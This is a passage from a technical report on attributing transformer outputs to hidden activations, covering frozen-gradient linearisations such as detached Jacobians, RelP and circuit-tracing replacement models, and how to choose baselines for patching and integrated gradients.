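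The remainder of 1 is the constant term of the tangent at h, 3h₁ − h₂ + 1. It differs from the baseline output g(0), which is 2 because the second ReLU is off at zero. Adding g(0) to the 5 would predict 7 instead of 6. The tangent is exact as long as both ReLUs stay on. It correctly gives 9 at (3, 1), but at (0, 2), where the first ReLU is off, it gives −1 instead of 1.

Only the biases above the cut enter the sum, so the split between activations and biases depends on the layer. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) computes the two totals at each layer for a class score. Biases can also be implicit. For example, batch normalisation subtracts a running average stored during training, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that such constants are often much larger than the explicit biases. For a smooth activation function σ, they count the gap σ(z) − σ′(z)·z as another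 implicit bias. This makes the decomposition exact for any activation function, but it moves more of the output into constants.

They argue for separate bias terms because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, so D numbers cannot describe it. They proved that no method with one number per input can, in general, both account for the full output and depend only on which linear piece the input lies in. Their example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and to 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. The second formula applies at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4). Integrated gradients from zero give x₁ and x₂ contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at the first point, and 10 and 6 at the second, so the ranking of the inputs flips even though the local formula is the same.

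Consider the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. With separate bias terms, the whole output of 1 goes to the bias outside the ReLU and none to x. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this approach because it needs no baseline. But it doesn't explain why the output is higher at x = 2 than at x = 0. Explaining that difference requires a baseline, in this case x = 0.

### Freezing the nonlinear factors of a transformer

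In a transformer, the products of gradient and activation don't sum to the output, even without biases. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced this mostly to attention and normalisation. They write each of these operations as an input-dependent factor times the input, and treat the factor as a constant in the backward pass only. This takes one extra function call per operation in standard software and leaves the model's output unchanged. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, also froze the activation functions, which makes the whole computation linear.

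A transformer normalises the residual stream vector before each attention or MLP layer by dividing it by a measure of its size. In RMSNorm, a common version, this measure is the root mean square. For h = (1, 7), the root mean square is 5, because the squares 1 and 49 average 25, and the normalised vector is (0.2, 1.4). Suppose the score is the second entry, 1.4. Doubling h would not change the score, so by the same scaling argument as before, gradient times activation must now total zero. The gradient with respect to h is (−0.028, 0.004), and the contributions of the two entries are −0.028 and +0.028.

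Ali and colleagues proved that this also happens with LayerNorm, where the total contribution below the layer is only ε/(ε + variance) of the total above it. Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Freezing the denominator at 5 gives the weights (0, 0.2) and contributions of 0 and 1.4, which restores the total. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but that step is already linear, so it doesn't need to be frozen.

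**Attention.** At each position j, an attention head adds up vectors from the positions i that it can read:

yⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ·Vxᵢ

V is a fixed matrix, but the attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from comparing the vectors at positions i and j, so the vectors affect the output both directly and through A. Ali and colleagues showed that the second route adds a covariance term to the total, which gives some heads too much or too little credit. Freezing A makes yⱼ a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the vector at position j gets no credit for helping to determine those weights.

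**Activation functions.** A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and an ordinary gradient already holds that factor fixed. Swish multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), and GELU has a similar form. Holding this factor fixed gives a slope equal to output divided by input, which is also the slope DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would use with a reference input of zero. For Swish at z = 1, this slope is 0.73, whereas the derivative is 0.93.

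Many language models use gated units, which multiply two signals computed from the same vector. An earlier version of Golden's paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives Llama's gated unit, SwiGLU, as Swish(Wx) times Zx, where W and Z are fixed matrices. Golden freezes the whole of Swish(Wx), so only Zx varies.

After these steps the backward pass meets only fixed matrices, fixed multipliers, fixed sums over positions and the additions of the residual stream. All of these are linear, and a chain of linear operations is linear. If the network has no biases, then

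g(h) = J⁺(h)·h

where J⁺ is the Jacobian with the factors frozen. Nothing is approximate here, because every frozen factor has its true value at h. The factors differ from input to input, so J⁺ does too. (A method called the R-lens averages such gradients over many inputs to get a single map.)

### Reconstructing an output and predicting a change

Exact reconstruction, which means that the surrogate reproduces the output at the actual activations, is a weak requirement. In the example from the start of the report, g(2, 1) = 4, and the weights (1.6, 0.8) reproduce this output because 1.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 4. Those weights are the activations multiplied by 0.8, and computing them requires no gradient and no information about the network beyond its output.

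Predicting the effect of changing the activations is a separate claim, and the normalisation example shows how far the two can differ. The table compares the true change in the score with both predictions, starting from (1, 7), where the score is 1.4.

| New activations | True change | Frozen gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1), entries swapped | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.19 |
| (1, 0), second entry removed | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.03 |
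| (1, 14), second entry doubled | +0.01 | +1.4 | +0.03 |

The swap leaves the size of the vector at 5, so holding the denominator fixed is correct. Removing the second entry changes the denominator, but the score is zero whatever the denominator is. Doubling the second entry nearly doubles the true denominator, which the frozen gradient does not account for. For very small changes, the ordinary gradient is correct by definition, and the frozen gradient overstates the effect of the second entry by a factor of 50.

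Exact reconstruction, like completeness, does not determine how credit is divided between units. The product h₁·h₂ at (2, 1) is 2. Freezing h₁ gives all of it to h₂, freezing h₂ gives all of it to h₁, and halving the ordinary gradient gives 1 to each, so the credit adds up to 2 in all three cases. Removing either unit alone would lower the product by 2, but none of the three methods predicts this for both units.

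### The detached Jacobian

Golden calls J⁺ the detached Jacobian and computes it for the whole model. The cut is at the bottom, so h is the list of token embeddings, and the output is the final vector from which the model computes its logits. Each input token gets its own matrix, and the sum of the products of each matrix and its token's embedding should equal the output vector. The main tests used Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and an appendix adds Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

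For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction had a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, while the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output. In Golden's earlier version, the error was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. Because the error shrinks as precision increases, it is rounding error, as the algebra predicts. The result confirms that every nonlinear step was held fixed and that the code is correct. It cannot show that the weights describe how the model would respond to other inputs.

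Golden states that the map is accurate only at the operating point and that a short distance away the matrices will be "extremely different". In a ReLU network, by contrast, one set of weights holds until a ReLU switches. Golden adds that the map's narrow range matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs to explore the space between them. This argument is reasonable when the map starts at the embeddings, but it does not apply to hidden layers, where patching and steering routinely produce activations that no prompt has produced.

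The paper also analyzes the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For the bridge prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions corresponded to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin".

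Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The stable rank may make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because it gives little weight to the smaller singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 uses four directions but has a stable rank of 1.03. The decomposition describes matrices computed with the nonlinear parts held fixed, and the model's actual sensitivity to its inputs may have a different structure.

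One experiment applies the matrices to new inputs. Golden computed the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of another prompt, and blended the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. However, Golden reports only three prompts in three models and gives no predicted effect to compare with a measured one. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 also maps almost every input to nearly the same output direction, so it could push the model towards "Bridge" whatever the new prompt was.

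The full computation takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, because it finds the weights for every entry of the output vector. Finding the weights for one logit takes only one backward pass.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) directly tests predicted changes. Relevance patching, or RelP, is attribution patching with the point gradient replaced by a weight from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and it needs no extra passes. LRP is an older method that passes the output score down the network layer by layer. Each unit's share of the score is called its relevance, and the rules for dividing it aim to keep the total constant from one layer to the next.

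In a transformer, most of these rules amount to freezing:

| Part of the network | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Hold the denominator constant |
| GELU or Swish activation | Hold the factor that multiplies the input constant |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Gated unit (product of two signals) | Halve the gradient, so that each signal gets half the credit |
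| Attention | Hold the attention pattern constant |

The halving rule removes the double counting of products. Only the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models needed it, because the others have no gated units. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it for any of their models, so their gradients pass through the attention patterns as usual.

They tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's sentence about John and Mary, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. For each model, they correlated each method's estimates with the effects measured with activation patching. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

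| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
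| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, attribution patching already scored above 0.9 in five of the eight models, so there was less room for improvement.

This is good evidence that frozen weights can predict changes even when they do not reproduce the output exactly. The RelP weights do not, because the attention patterns are not frozen and several of the models have biases. The swapped entries in the normalisation example suggest why the weights still work. Two prompts that differ only in their names probably produce residual stream vectors of similar size, so a frozen denominator is nearly correct while the ordinary gradient is far off. If so, RelP should be less accurate when a patch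 changes the vector's size a lot, for example by replacing a large component with zeros.

There are other reasons for caution. A correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all three times too large would still give a correlation of 1. All the numbers come from one task. In each model family tested at more than one size, RelP's correlation for the residual stream falls as model size increases, to 0.55 in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

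In a second experiment, which changed many components together, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits that match verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M. The components were either the model's own neurons or features, which are units that a separately trained network extracts from the activations and are often easier to interpret. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's performance it kept when they replaced everything outside it with average values. Circuits from RelP scored about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps when the components were features, and better when they were neurons. RelP used about a tenth of the compute, but it requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture first.

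### The frozen replacement model in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used frozen gradients to follow a computation through its intermediate steps in a small 18-layer language model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers, because freezing the activation functions would have left them with neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept.

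The substitute is imperfect. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced the MLPs entirely, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model in three steps:

1. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. They froze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt.
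3. They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the MLP's, equal to the difference.

The input to each feature is then a sum with one term per earlier source:

input to feature t = Σₛ aₛ·wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of source s, which may be a feature, a token embedding or an error term, and wₛₜ is the gradient of feature t's input with respect to that source, with the nonlinear parts held fixed. The products aₛwₛₜ are the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt to the output. The direct links are linear, but each feature still applies a threshold to its input, so the model as a whole is not a single linear map like Golden's.

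The local replacement model matches every activation and logit of the original on its prompt. As with the detached Jacobian, this is true by construction, because the error terms make up any difference. The match would hold even if a transcoder always output zero. The error terms have no incoming edges, so whatever passes through them is unexplained. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

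An exact match does not mean the same mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. In one test, Haiku was adding 36 and 59. When they inverted the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the ones digit changed, as expected if separate pathways compute the two digits, as in the graph. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one.

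They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The directions drifted gradually, but the sizes became badly wrong, and they suspect the missing normalisation denominators are the cause. The doubled entry in the earlier example is consistent with this, because the real denominator shrinks the effect when a vector grows and the frozen one does not. The graphs are therefore more reliable about which features influence which, and in what direction, than about how much.

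The perturbation experiments in these tests also kept the attention patterns fixed, so any effect that a feature has by redirecting attention is missing from both the prediction and the measurement. In one graph, which shows how the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers think that its main role is to shape the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains the attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs.

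## Choosing the baseline

The baseline b appears twice in the surrogate g(b) + w·(h − b). It sets the constant term g(b), and it is subtracted from h, so a unit with the same activation in b and h contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The distance between b and h is also the distance over which the linear approximation has to hold.

In the two-unit example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reduces the rise that the surrogate has to account for from 4 to 2, since g(1, 1) = 2. The gradient at h = (2, 1) is still (2, 3), but only the first unit differs from the baseline, so the contributions are 2 and 0. Their total equals the actual rise, as it did for the earlier changes to a single unit, whereas the same gradient gave a rise of 7 from (0, 0).

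A small error does not by itself justify a nearby baseline, because with b = h the error is zero and the surrogate explains nothing. Lee and Han, in *Libra-CAM* (2022), prove that the error of the point gradient vanishes as the baseline moves along a straight line towards the actual activations. They conclude that any reference activations will do, but the proof covers only short steps. In the example, moving h one-hundredth of the way to (0, 0) lowers the score by 0.0698, and the gradient predicts 0.07. Over the whole distance, the gradient predicts a drop of 7, while the actual drop is 4.

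### Baseline inputs and baselines set at the layer

One way to get b is to run the lower layers on a baseline input x′. The constant g(b) is then the network's output for x′ whichever layer is cut, so complete contributions at different layers add up to the same total. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, set one baseline for a whole vision transformer at its input, then sum each image patch's integrated gradients over the layers.

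The alternative is to write values such as zeros or averages directly into the layer, but there may be no input that produces them. For example, the lower layer used earlier has h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1). Here h₁ = 1 only at x = 1/2, where h₂ = 0, so no input produces the convenient baseline (1, 1). Averaging real activations does not avoid the problem, since the mean of (0, 0) and (2, 1) is (1, 1/2), which no input produces either. The upper network still returns a score for such activations, but it was not trained on them.

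A baseline input can cause similar trouble if it is unlike the training data. A black image is often used to represent "no image". Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, fed one to VGG19, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Equal probabilities would be 0.001 per class, but the network gave higher ones to "matchstick", "nematode" (0.057) and "digital clock" (0.03). For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends embeddings of all zeros. The paper acknowledges that no text produces them, but argues that they work because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors.

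Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured what an unnatural input does inside a language model. They corrupted prompts either by adding large random noise to the embeddings of key tokens or by replacing those tokens with similar ones, which kept the prompt an ordinary sentence. In one experiment, GPT-2 small completed 500 sentences like the one about John and Mary. A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

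The damage also affected the patching results. Restoring the clean outputs of the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise. With noise, the measured effect was negative for a head that earlier work had found helpful.

A second experiment patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL, several layers at a time, on 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak. All of these effects were measured by exact patching, without gradients. The choice of corruption therefore changes the quantity that a surrogate has to estimate, and better weights cannot remove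 the difference.

### Zero and the mean

Multiplying gradients by activations without choosing a baseline implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Cui and Fan point out that gradient-weighted methods in general assume a linear function through the origin. A zero baseline is reasonable in a layer of ReLU units, because a unit at zero is off, which is a normal state. The contributions then describe what the active units add compared with being off.

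The weakness of a zero baseline is that units already at zero get no credit. If switching a unit on would have lowered the score, the score may be high because the unit is off, but its contribution is still zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, gives a medical example. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0. With a zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk.

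Zero doesn't mean "off" in the residual stream, and a zero baseline causes a further problem at normalisation steps. In the earlier RMSNorm example, the activations (1, 7) gave a score of 1.4, and so does any positive multiple of them that isn't very close to zero. Along the line from zero, the score therefore rises from 0 to 1.4 almost entirely next to the baseline, where the tiny constant in the denominator takes effect. An integral with ordinary steps misses this rise, so its contributions add up to zero.

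Using the mean activations over a dataset as the baseline instead shows how an input differs from the average. Anything constant across the dataset drops out, so the choice of dataset matters. The mean over prompts for a single task removes everything those prompts share, which the mean over general text would leave in. The constant term is the output at the mean activations, which is easy to mistake for the mean output over the dataset. In the example, the inputs x = 0 and x = 1 have scores of 0 and 4, which average 2, but the score at the mean activations is g(1, 1/2) = 1.

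### A contrasting prompt

Attribution patching takes its baseline activations from a second prompt, so it explains why the model gives one answer instead of another. The lower layers actually produce these activations, and anything the two prompts have in common cancels. A head that detects that the sentence calls for a name may be essential, but it gets zero attribution if its output is the same on both prompts.

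Small changes to the contrast can therefore change which components patching identifies. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject in the sentences about names, patching detected at most one of the three main name movers. When they instead changed the first mention of the subject and the other person's name, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that the first corruption traces which name or position is the answer, while the second traces the names themselves. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) accordingly recommends testing a range of corrupted prompts.

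*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) raises two objections to this kind of baseline. First, the two prompts usually have to match token for token except in a few places, which takes ingenuity and may be impossible for general behaviours. Second, the replacement activations still depend on the original input, so they can carry useful information about it. The second objection matters only when measuring everything a component contributes, because someone studying a specific contrast wants that shared information held fixed.

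### Averaging over many baselines

A single baseline may be unrepresentative. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data, and call the result expected gradients. The method is also known as GradientSHAP. Written for a hidden layer, the contribution of unit i is

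E[(hᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂g/∂hᵢ(b + α(h − b))]

where E is the average over random baselines b and random positions α between 0 and 1. Each sample needs only one gradient, because it draws a new baseline and a new position together. The constant term becomes the average of g(b), and the contributions add up to g(h) minus that average.

The table shows the results for the two-unit example, where the true score is 4. Each prediction is the constant plus the two contributions.

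| Baseline | Constant | Contributions, gradient at h | Prediction | Contributions, path average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4, 3 | 7 | 7/3, 5/3 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2, 0 | 4 | 2, 0 | 4 |
| Average of the two results | 1 | 3, 3/2 | 5.5 | 13/6, 5/6 | 4 |
| Mean baseline (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 3, 3/2 | 4.75 | 21/8, 9/8 | 4 |

When the weights are the gradient at h, they do not depend on the baseline b, so averaging the contributions over two baselines gives the same contributions as using the mean baseline. Only the constant differs. Sampling baselines therefore divides the credit no differently from using their mean, unless the weights come from the path.

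Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with ordinary integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, which they report as significant (p = 0.000072). The margins were mostly small, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The measures also overlap heavily, so a test that treats them as 18 independent trials overstates the evidence.

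The SHAP software library applies the method to hidden layers. Its *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses a set of photographs as the baseline distribution and takes 200 samples per explanation by default. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee observed that expected gradients converge more slowly than integrated gradients, because the samples have to cover the baselines as well as the path. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that the method often overstates the importance of irrelevant background, probably because the background of the photograph being explained always differs from those of the random baseline photographs.

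Lee and Han use a narrower set of baselines. For each class, they collect activations from training images to which the classifier gives that class a probability below 0.0001. They subtract each baseline from the actual activations in the last convolutional layer, multiply the difference by the point gradient, and average the resulting heat maps. They conjecture that the subtraction removes features unrelated to the class.

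They scored each map by masking the image with it and measuring how the probability of the class changed. The next table gives the scores as they added the parts of the method one at a time (higher is better). They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,442 from Pascal VOC.

| Images and network | No references | With references | Plus filtering | Plus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.273 |
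| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.223 | 0.267 |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.386 | 0.403 | 0.408 | 0.428 |
| Pascal VOC, VGG16 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The references alone bring a gain of 2% to 11%. On ImageNet, most of the improvement comes from the last two steps, which keep the references and the threshold whose masked images get the highest class probability. The score also increases with this probability, so only the modest gain from the references alone is evidence about baselines.

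### A baseline with a neutral output

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) chooses the baseline according to how people use the model. If a bank refuses credit when the predicted risk of default exceeds 0.5, then 0.5 is the neutral value, and the baseline should be an input for which the model outputs exactly 0.5. The contributions then explain why a prediction is above or below the threshold.

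Many baselines have the same output. Suppose the neutral value in the two-unit example is 2. The baselines (1, 1) and (2, 1/3) both have this output, and both give exact surrogates. With (1, 1), all the credit for the rise from 2 to 4 goes to the first unit, while with (2, 1/3) it all goes to the second.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a rule they call fairness. For a single-layer model, they set every feature with a positive weight to the pth percentile of its distribution, and every feature with a negative weight to the (100 − p)th. They then raise p from zero until the output reaches the neutral value. With more layers, they work backwards from the output, which produces many baselines. The computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules the method out for a large upper network.

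They tested small networks on 100 synthetic datasets and on credit card default records. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero on all the data. Confidence had to end at zero with this baseline, because replacing every feature with a neutral baseline gives a neutral output by definition. They also removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured the loss in performance. On this test, the training distribution did best on the synthetic data and the neutral baseline on the credit data.

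Lerma and Lucas use gradients to look for a neutral baseline instead. They adjusted the black image until VGG19 gave all classes similar probabilities, between 0.0001 and 0.0036. The new image still looked black, and in the one example they show, the heat maps from hidden layers hardly changed.

### A constant fitted to do the least damage

Ablation removes a component by replacing its activation. Li and Janson distinguish two ways this can harm a model. Deletion removes information the later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. To measure what a component contributes, they want to isolate the effect of deletion.

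Their optimal ablation replaces the activation A(x) with the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least on average:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. Because a is constant, setting the component to it removes all the information the component carried about the input. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement independent of the input, including zero, the mean or an activation from a random other input, has a lower expected loss.

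The mean is not always the best baseline, as the upper network of the two-unit example shows. Suppose h₁ is always 0, while h₂ is 2 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so the scores are 1 and 0. The mean of h₂ is 1, which leaves the ReLU at its threshold and gives a score of 0 for every input, with a mean squared error of 1/2. Setting h₂ to 3/2, a value no input produces, gives a score of 1/2, midway between the two real scores, and halves the error.

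Li and Janson found the constant with gradient descent, starting from the mean. They compared replacements for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task with two names. For the median component, the middle column gives the damage from the fitted constant as a share of the damage from each alternative. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from contrasting prompts.

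| Replacement | Damage from fitted constant, relative to this | Rank correlation with contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The theorem guarantees that the fitted constant does less damage than the first three, but it doesn't guarantee such a large gap. By this account, about two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation comes from spoofing. The rank correlation is more independent support, because the fitting did not use the contrasting prompts.

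The result held when they removed many connections at once. In circuits of 1,000 edges for the same task, fitted constants gave a loss 32% lower than contrasting prompts and 62% lower than means. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) similarly learns baseline values for input features. On a decision tree for handwritten digits, where the true Shapley values are known, the learned baselines gave more accurate results than the other baselines tried.

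A fitted constant has two drawbacks as the baseline for a linear surrogate. It requires an optimisation for each task. It also depends on which other components change, so constants fitted to one component at a time are not necessarily the best baseline for a whole layer.

### Tests of one baseline against another

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared baselines for integrated gradients on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, using the classifier Inception V4, but did not name a best baseline. They ranked the pixels, removed the highest-ranked ones and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Random pixel values and photographs from the training set were better baselines than most. A blurred copy of the image did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted region, all the baselines did about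 equally well and barely better than random noise.

As the blur result suggests, a test has to replace the parts it removes with something, and this favours the baseline that most resembles the replacement. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) faces the same difficulty in its comparison of baselines inside language models. It uses edge attribution patching to find circuits, taking the replacement activations from the mean, a contrasting prompt or fitted constants. The score is the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better.

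| Task and model | Mean | Contrasting prompt | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Two names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Contrasting prompts were a better baseline than the mean in all 11 combinations of task and language model, including models with up to 8 billion parameters, for which there are no results with fitted constants. However, the test itself replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from contrasting prompts, which is partly why Mueller and colleagues expected this result.

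They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, which allows a test without replacement. The score measures how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the others, and higher is better. The order reversed, with 0.78 for the mean, 0.77 for the fitted constant and 0.73 for the contrasting prompt. The gap is narrow and comes from one small model, so it doesn't establish that the mean is better, but it suggests that part of the contrasting prompt's lead in the other tests comes from the match between baseline and test.

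### Absence, neutrality or contrast

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for absence, because people imagine a cause missing when they blame an event on it. It also recommends a baseline with a score near zero, so that the contributions can be read as dividing the output itself. But it warns that a low score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give the photograph a score of zero for "elephant". If the altered photograph were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the contributions.

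Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee object to using a baseline to represent absence, because a network has no value that means "missing". A black baseline hides the black parts of a killer whale, and a baseline of any other colour hides the parts that match it. Optimal ablation does not need a naturally empty value, because it defines absence as a lack of information about the input.

The argument for a neutral baseline is that a score matters because a decision depends on it, and an arbitrary baseline has no connection to that decision. This determines what g(b) should be but not which b to use, since different baselines, such as (1, 1) and (2, 1/3), can give the same g(b).

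Comparing the input with a specific alternative requires no theory of missing information, but it gives a narrow answer. *GANMEX*, which explains why a classifier chose one class over another, says that researchers usually treat the baseline as an afterthought and default to a uniform value. A baseline as different as possible from the input would give every unit a chance of credit, but Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee object that it contains a lot of information about the input and so does not represent missing information.

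For hidden layers, the case for using a contrast as the baseline is strongest when a natural one exists. The network produces both sets of activations, g(b) is a real output, and patching can measure the effect that the surrogate predicts. A baseline that represents absence is harder to check, because measuring the effect of absence requires first choosing a replacement value. It is still better for finding everything a component does, including what it does equally in both prompts.

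### Choosing and testing a baseline

1. Write down the difference to be explained, for example the score for "Mary" over "John" on this prompt compared with the prompt where Mary gives the bag. Use a contrasting input if there is one, and a distribution of inputs if the comparison is with typical behaviour. Use zero for units that are normally off, and a fitted constant to measure the effect of removing a component.
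2. Run the upper network on b and look at the output. If b was supposed to be neutral, the scores should show it. Compare the size of the activations and a few familiar attention patterns with those on ordinary inputs, since Zhang and Nanda's noisy prompts would have failed this check.
3. Compare the surrogate's predicted total with g(h) − g(b). If the point gradient misses badly, average along the path or choose a closer baseline that still answers the question.
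4. Repeat the calculation with several baselines that answer the same question, such as other names in the same sentence or new samples from the same dataset. Record how often the top-ranked units and the signs of their contributions change. A ranking that depends on which name was drawn is unreliable.
5. Try a baseline that answers a different question, such as the mean in place of a contrasting prompt. Disagreement here is not necessarily an error, but it limits the conclusion to the comparison that was made.
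6. Patch the highest-ranked units, and some low-ranked ones, with the values from b. Then patch them with a replacement that played no part in the ranking, so that the test does not simply favour the baseline that produced it.

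## One linear map per layer for all inputs

Each surrogate so far is built for a single input, and its weights can be inaccurate for other inputs. To find out what a layer's activations do in general, researchers need weights that stay the same for all inputs. They usually compute the Jacobian on many inputs and average the results, which gives one fixed matrix for the layer.

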